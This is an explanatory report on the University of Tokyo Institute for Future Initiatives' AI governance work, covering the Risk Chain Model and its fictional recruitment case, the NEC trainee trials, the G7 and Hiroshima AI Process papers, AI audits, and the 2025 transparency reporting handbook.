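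AI governance at IFI also depended heavily on one person, Ema, who became an associate professor there in April 2021 and moved her main post to Tokyo College in November 2023. She stayed on at IFI as affiliated faculty and as a member of the technology governance unit. But she holds some of her most prominent positions, such as her membership of the United Nations advisory body on AI, personally and not for IFI, so it would be misleading to count everything she has done since the move as IFI's work.

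IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI research and technology, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. The group listed "The University of Tokyo" among them but did not name IFI, so the university's membership is not evidence either way.

AI is therefore one of IFI's main subjects, and probably the one its technology governance unit is best known for, but IFI as a whole is not an AI institute.

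The AI Governance Project held four panel discussions between January and July 2025 on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU's AI Act, continuing a series that began in December 2024. It has also produced recommendations on how organisations report their AI practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023. The project remains part of IFI's technology governance unit, but because Ema is at Tokyo College, it is hard to tell how much of this work IFI did. IFI's contribution in 2026 is even harder to identify, because it is unclear from the minutes whether that January's policy recommendation was about AI.

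## What the institute proposed on AI to companies and governments

IFI's best-known advice to companies is the Risk Chain Model, a method for working out how an AI service could go wrong and who should do what about it. Takashi Matsumoto, who worked for both Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and the university, developed it with Arisa Ema. The Japanese version of their IFI paper is dated 4 June 2020, and the English version, *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020), followed in July.

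### The trouble with checklists

By 2020 governments had written many sets of AI principles, and some had turned theirs into questionnaires. A trial version from the European Commission had 129 items. Matsumoto and Ema worried that a company working through such a list would spend a lot of money and lose sight of the few risks that mattered for its own service. Fairness, for example, is crucial for an AI that judges job applicants but hardly matters for one that inspects bridges for cracks, where the danger is that the AI will fail in poor light or on an unfamiliar surface.

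They were also concerned about how Japanese companies build AI. Google or Facebook can collect the data, train the model and run the service itself. In Japan, different firms often do these jobs, so no single firm can see or fix all the risks. Better AI models alone would not be enough, because a model that works well in tests may perform worse when conditions change or people misuse it.

Matsumoto and Ema took part of their approach from accounting. To prevent fictitious sales, a company can check the customer's credit, confirm the delivery, have the customer inspect the goods and confirm the amount owed. Any one check can fail, but a fake sale goes through only if all four do. The same reasoning applies to AI, as long as the checks do not all depend on the same faulty information.

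### Three layers and five steps

The model divides the sources of risk into three layers:

- The AI system: the data, the AI model, other software and the computers they run on.
- The service provider: its code of conduct, daily operations and communication with users.
- The users: what they understand about the service, what they do with it and the conditions they use it in.

The layers contain 38 elements in total, such as data balance, auditability and proper use. Separating the layers helps because one principle can require different work from different people. For example, explaining an AI's decision requires developers to make the model output its reasons, and the provider to put those reasons in terms a user can follow.

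The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) sets out five steps:

1. Define what the service should achieve, including social responsibilities such as safety. If two aims conflict, decide which comes first.
2. Think of scenarios that would prevent the service from achieving these aims, and decide which matter most.
3. For each important scenario, draw a line through the elements involved, in the order in which the problems would appear. This line is the risk chain. It can start in any layer and does not have to run in one direction.
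4. Choose countermeasures, called controls, for the elements on the line, taking into account the size of the risk and the cost.
5. Put together the controls from all the chains and list what each person or department has to do.

Matsumoto and Ema advised companies to start with controls that greatly reduce risk and are cheap and easy to manage. Companies do not need a control for every element. The model does not calculate how much each control helps, so the choice still depends on the participants' judgement.

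### The recruitment example

The guide's example is a fictional global firm, Company A, which uses AI to screen job applications. Its AI department trains a model on past applications and their results. The model passes or fails each new application and highlights the keywords that influenced the result. A recruiter uses this as advice, and the head of personnel approves the decision. The model learns from new results every day.

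Company A wants to maintain or improve the quality of its hiring, reduce costs, provide the service to its group companies and recruit fairly. The guide lists 16 scenarios that could undermine these goals. Half concern the quality of hiring, such as false applications misleading the AI or recruiters relying on it too much. The others include excessive costs, unfair results for a particular group, leaks of private data, and an employee working out which phrases the AI rates highly and illegally leaking them outside the company.

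The company's target is 70% precision, meaning that 70% of the applicants who pass the screening should receive a job offer. If the AI recommends 100 people and the company interviews them all, it meets the target if 70 get offers.

Precision does not measure how many good applicants the AI rejected. Suppose 1,000 people applied and the AI selected 100, of whom 70 were good. Its precision is 70% regardless of how many of the 900 rejected applicants the company would have hired. If the company would have hired 30 of them, the AI found 70 of the 100 good applicants, but if it would have hired 630, the AI found only 70 of 700.

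The guide does not use recall, the share of good applicants that the AI finds, because Company A lacks the data. The institute's later paper, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), points out that employers can review the people they hired but cannot check whether those they rejected were unsuitable. A company could get a rough idea by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, but the guide does not suggest this.

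The guide also confuses precision with accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are right. Company A does not release a new version of the model if its "correct answer rate" falls below 70%, but this rate measures accuracy. If only one applicant in ten is good, an AI that rejects everybody is right 90% of the time.

The guide works through scenario R001, in which the company cannot evaluate the AI's performance properly for each type of job. An AI that is good at choosing salespeople may be bad at choosing engineers, and an overall figure of 70% could hide this. The chain has nine controls:

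| Order | Control | Who carries it out | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a suitable performance target for each type of job | Personnel departments of Company A and the group company | Service provider |
| 2 | Set up an organisation that can develop a model for each type of job | Company A's personnel department | Service provider |
| 3 | Provide separate computing environments for developing the models | Company A's IT department | AI system |
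| 4 | Obtain enough training data for each type of job | Company A's AI department | AI system |
| 5 | Develop a model that predicts well enough for each type of job | Company A's AI department | AI system |
| 6 | Feed the pass and fail results back to the models | Recruiter at the group company | User |
| 7 | Keep records of how people use the service | Company A's IT department | AI system |
| 8 | Check the performance of each model | Personnel departments of Company A and the group company | Service provider |
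| 9 | Retrain the models | Company A's personnel department | Service provider |

The AI department is responsible for only two of the nine controls. This is a good argument for the method, because a company that left R001 to its programmers would miss most of the work. The sixth control is an obvious weak point, because if recruiters enter the results carelessly, the company will check and retrain its models using bad information. The guide treats inaccurate feedback as a separate scenario, R006, with its own controls.

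Matsumoto and Ema had used the same company in their 2020 paper, but with only seven scenarios, and their R001 was unfair predictions about people of a particular country, race, gender or age. They divided the causes into failures to prevent, detect and respond to the problem. Their controls included balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, removing gender and nationality from the factors the model considers, and having recruiters check for discrimination before the final decision. The later checks are important because other details, such as the name of a school, can often reveal gender even after it is removed.

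### Eleven cases and one trial

IFI published 11 case studies between July 2021 and April 2022, according to its *AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group*. They cover recruitment, unstaffed shops, power line inspection, defect detection, a robot that gives directions, the likelihood of reoffending, loans, cancer diagnosis, smart appliances, a driverless bus and plant operation. All are fictional, including the plant case, which the engineering company Chiyoda helped with as a typical example rather than an assessment of its own system. Fictional cases let companies discuss problems without embarrassment, but they cannot show whether the controls work. *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2021) also sorts the aims and risks of 30 AI services, based on discussions with experts.

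NEC tried the model as a training tool. It had noticed that much of what people know about running AI services is never written down, and that people in different positions worry about different risks. After a workshop in September 2021 on the unstaffed shop, NEC ran a longer trial from April to July 2022 with four trainees from its one-year AI course. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model to Practice* (2022) describes the trial in detail. Two trainees from banks examined a hypothetical AI for screening mortgage applications, and two from Daikin, which makes air conditioners, examined one that predicts breakdowns and plans repairs. They learned the method in April, discussed AI cases in May and risk scenarios in June, and presented their risk chains in July.

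In one of the Daikin team's scenarios, a local heatwave distorts the AI's predictions, so the AI sends too many repair staff to one area. The Daikin team proposed keeping the AI system accurate and recording the reasons for its decisions. The provider would compare the situation with past abnormal weather and show why the AI was moving staff. The repair team would have a procedure ready for when the AI failed, and would make its own decision.

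The trainees liked the method. One of the bankers, with no background in data science, said he had realised that data scientists could not control the risks alone. A Daikin trainee thought a chain could also serve as a flow chart for keeping work going when something went wrong. His colleague said the two of them knew the users' side well, but that including AI developers would have deepened the discussion.

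The method also drew criticism. Makoto Koizumi, from a council that promotes digital skills, said companies would need a clearer picture of the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Matsumoto agreed, and said they should specify who would benefit, over how many years and at what cost. Hirohiko Ito of NEC asked how far a real business could go in considering risks, a question the method does not settle.

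In *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel*, Ito and Ito (2024) concluded from interviews that the workshops helped people notice risks and see why they had to share out responsibility. This is plausible, but the evidence is comments from a few people involved in the trial, which used imaginary AI services and had no comparison group using a checklist. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Risk Chain Model reduces harm from AI.

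IFI does not seem to have updated the model for generative AI, which produces text or images, or for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The study group's page still offers version 1.0 of the guide, and none of its cases is about either technology. The university's AI Governance Project site now lists the group under past projects. The *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) from Kitahama Partners, a Japanese law firm, dates the shift towards agents to 2025, three years after the last case.

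The three layers could still be useful for an agent, but many of the existing controls assume that a person sees the AI's advice before anything happens, and an agent may take many steps before anyone looks. Matsumoto and Ema wrote in 2020 that people should review the risk factors regularly as technology and public expectations changed, and their model now needs such a review.

### Advice to the G7

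Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and the AI Governance Project wrote two papers for the occasion. In March the Institute for Future Initiatives proposed that all use of AI should respect human rights and democratic values, and that rules should take account of the place and field in which people use it. It asked the G7 to take four actions:

- Adopt international standards for managing AI risks, and share examples of good practice.
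- Support research on how people and AI can work together.
- Teach people to use and govern AI responsibly.
- Support discussions among governments, companies, experts and citizens.

The project argued that AI is difficult to guarantee in advance or verify afterwards, so companies need to be more open about how they manage it. It also warned that strict early rules on generative AI could keep small companies out and leave a few large ones in control.

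After their May summit, the G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on how organisations should handle advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, includes the leaders' statement of 30 October 2023, which endorsed 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct. The code calls for international technical standards, as IFI had. An additional principle for everyone involved in AI encourages responsible use, which is close to IFI's proposal on education. None of the code's 11 headings is about research on people and AI working together.

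According to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, 49 countries and regions supported a Hiroshima "Friends Group" in May 2024. This partly matches IFI's call for wider discussion, but IFI had also wanted citizens and companies to take part.

The project's September paper, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), again calls for such discussions and also for "interoperability", meaning that countries keep different rules but make them work together. Its most original part is about responsibility. One company may develop a model, another train it further and a third sell the service, so a victim may not know whom to blame. The paper lists each company's responsibilities to the others and proposes that contracts make these clear. It also says that public bodies should watch for unfair terms, since the developer is often a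 start-up dealing with a large corporation.

Insurance could pay for some of the harm, but insurers need to estimate how likely it is. For useful services that will probably cause some accidents, the paper suggests a fund for victims.

Interoperability became central to Japan's policy, according to CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. Japan has made less progress on responsibility. Under its AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act has no penalties of its own. CSIS also found it was still unclear who would be liable if an AI carried out a legally required inspection and failed. CSIS's account of the act does not mention a victims' fund.

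### The European convention and AI audits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a convention on AI, and Japan was an observer. Such conventions are binding, but each country chooses how to meet its obligations. In *International Collaboration in AI Governance*, the Institute for Future Initiatives' technology governance unit called on the Japanese government to take an active part in the negotiations and work out which existing laws would already comply. This was difficult for Japan, which had mostly used guidelines. The unit also wanted Japan to develop methods for assessing AI's effects and to start planning an independent oversight body, whose experts would stay long enough to become known in other countries.

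The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, and Japan signed it in February 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since planned ways of evaluating AI systems, which fits the second proposal. The third proposal, for an independent body, is further off. The 2025 act lets the government investigate AI risks and advise companies, but the prime minister heads the new AI headquarters, so it is hardly independent.

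The October 2023 paper on audits recommends deciding how a system of AI audits should work, training auditors, and keeping the methods up to date. The institute gave practical reasons why so few companies had their AI audited. No Japanese law required it, a thorough audit was expensive, and an auditor who made a mistake might be liable for more than the fee. The public might also expect too much, such as an assurance that a recruitment AI is free of bias, when an auditor can only confirm that it meets a chosen definition of fairness or that the company follows its own procedures.

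Three of the six members of the study group worked for Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, which could profit from a new market for audits.

Japan does not generally require AI audits. CSIS describes the country's business guidelines as voluntary, but the AI Safety Institute's plans include methods for checking that systems meet requirements, which could later become a basis for audits.

### Agreement or influence?

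Later policy matched IFI's proposals on several points, but there seems to be no direct evidence that IFI was the cause. Some of its ideas were already circulating. The September paper took its discussion of interoperability partly from a plan G7 ministers had issued in April. The audit paper acknowledges that the government's AI Strategy Council had already mentioned audits, and the Japan Deep Learning Association (2023) had called for international standards to base them on.

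IFI had access to influential people. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo engineering professor, commented on both G7 papers, and he is probably the Matsuo who praises the speed of the negotiations in the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024). The head of the OECD's AI unit commented on the March paper. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now publishes the Hiroshima reports. IFI probably had some influence through these contacts, but they could equally have brought official thinking into its papers.

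### The Hiroshima handbook

Ema has continued this work outside IFI, at Tokyo College. With Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University and Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, who had helped to draft the September 2023 paper, she wrote *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide for organisations that want to report under the Hiroshima process. Its foreword is dated 27 November 2025, and Tokyo College appears to have posted the English version in January 2026.

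The reporting form has seven sections and 39 items. By November 2025, 24 organisations from eight countries had submitted reports. Nine were from Japan and seven from the United States, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The handbook explains how to choose a team, collect documents, decide what to cover, get approval, submit the report and update it every year. It advises companies to write "not yet implemented" where this is true rather than leave a blank. The telecoms company KDDI used generative AI to write first drafts from public documents, and its staff then checked the drafts.

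As in the Risk Chain Model, technical, legal and personnel staff have to work out together who is responsible for what. The handbook is weaker on checking the answers. Reporting is voluntary and requires no formal audit, which helps small companies but also makes it easier to exaggerate. The handbook's evidence for the benefits of reporting comes from companies that chose to report, and they are likely to describe their own reports as worthwhile.

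Ema and colleagues also proposed that the OECD remove overlapping questions and ask developers and service providers different ones. IFI had already distinguished between the two groups in 2023. The OECD publishes the reports as PDF files, and when a company updates its report, the old version disappears. The handbook recommends that the OECD keep old versions and mark the changes, so that readers can see whether a company has improved or has quietly dropped a promise.
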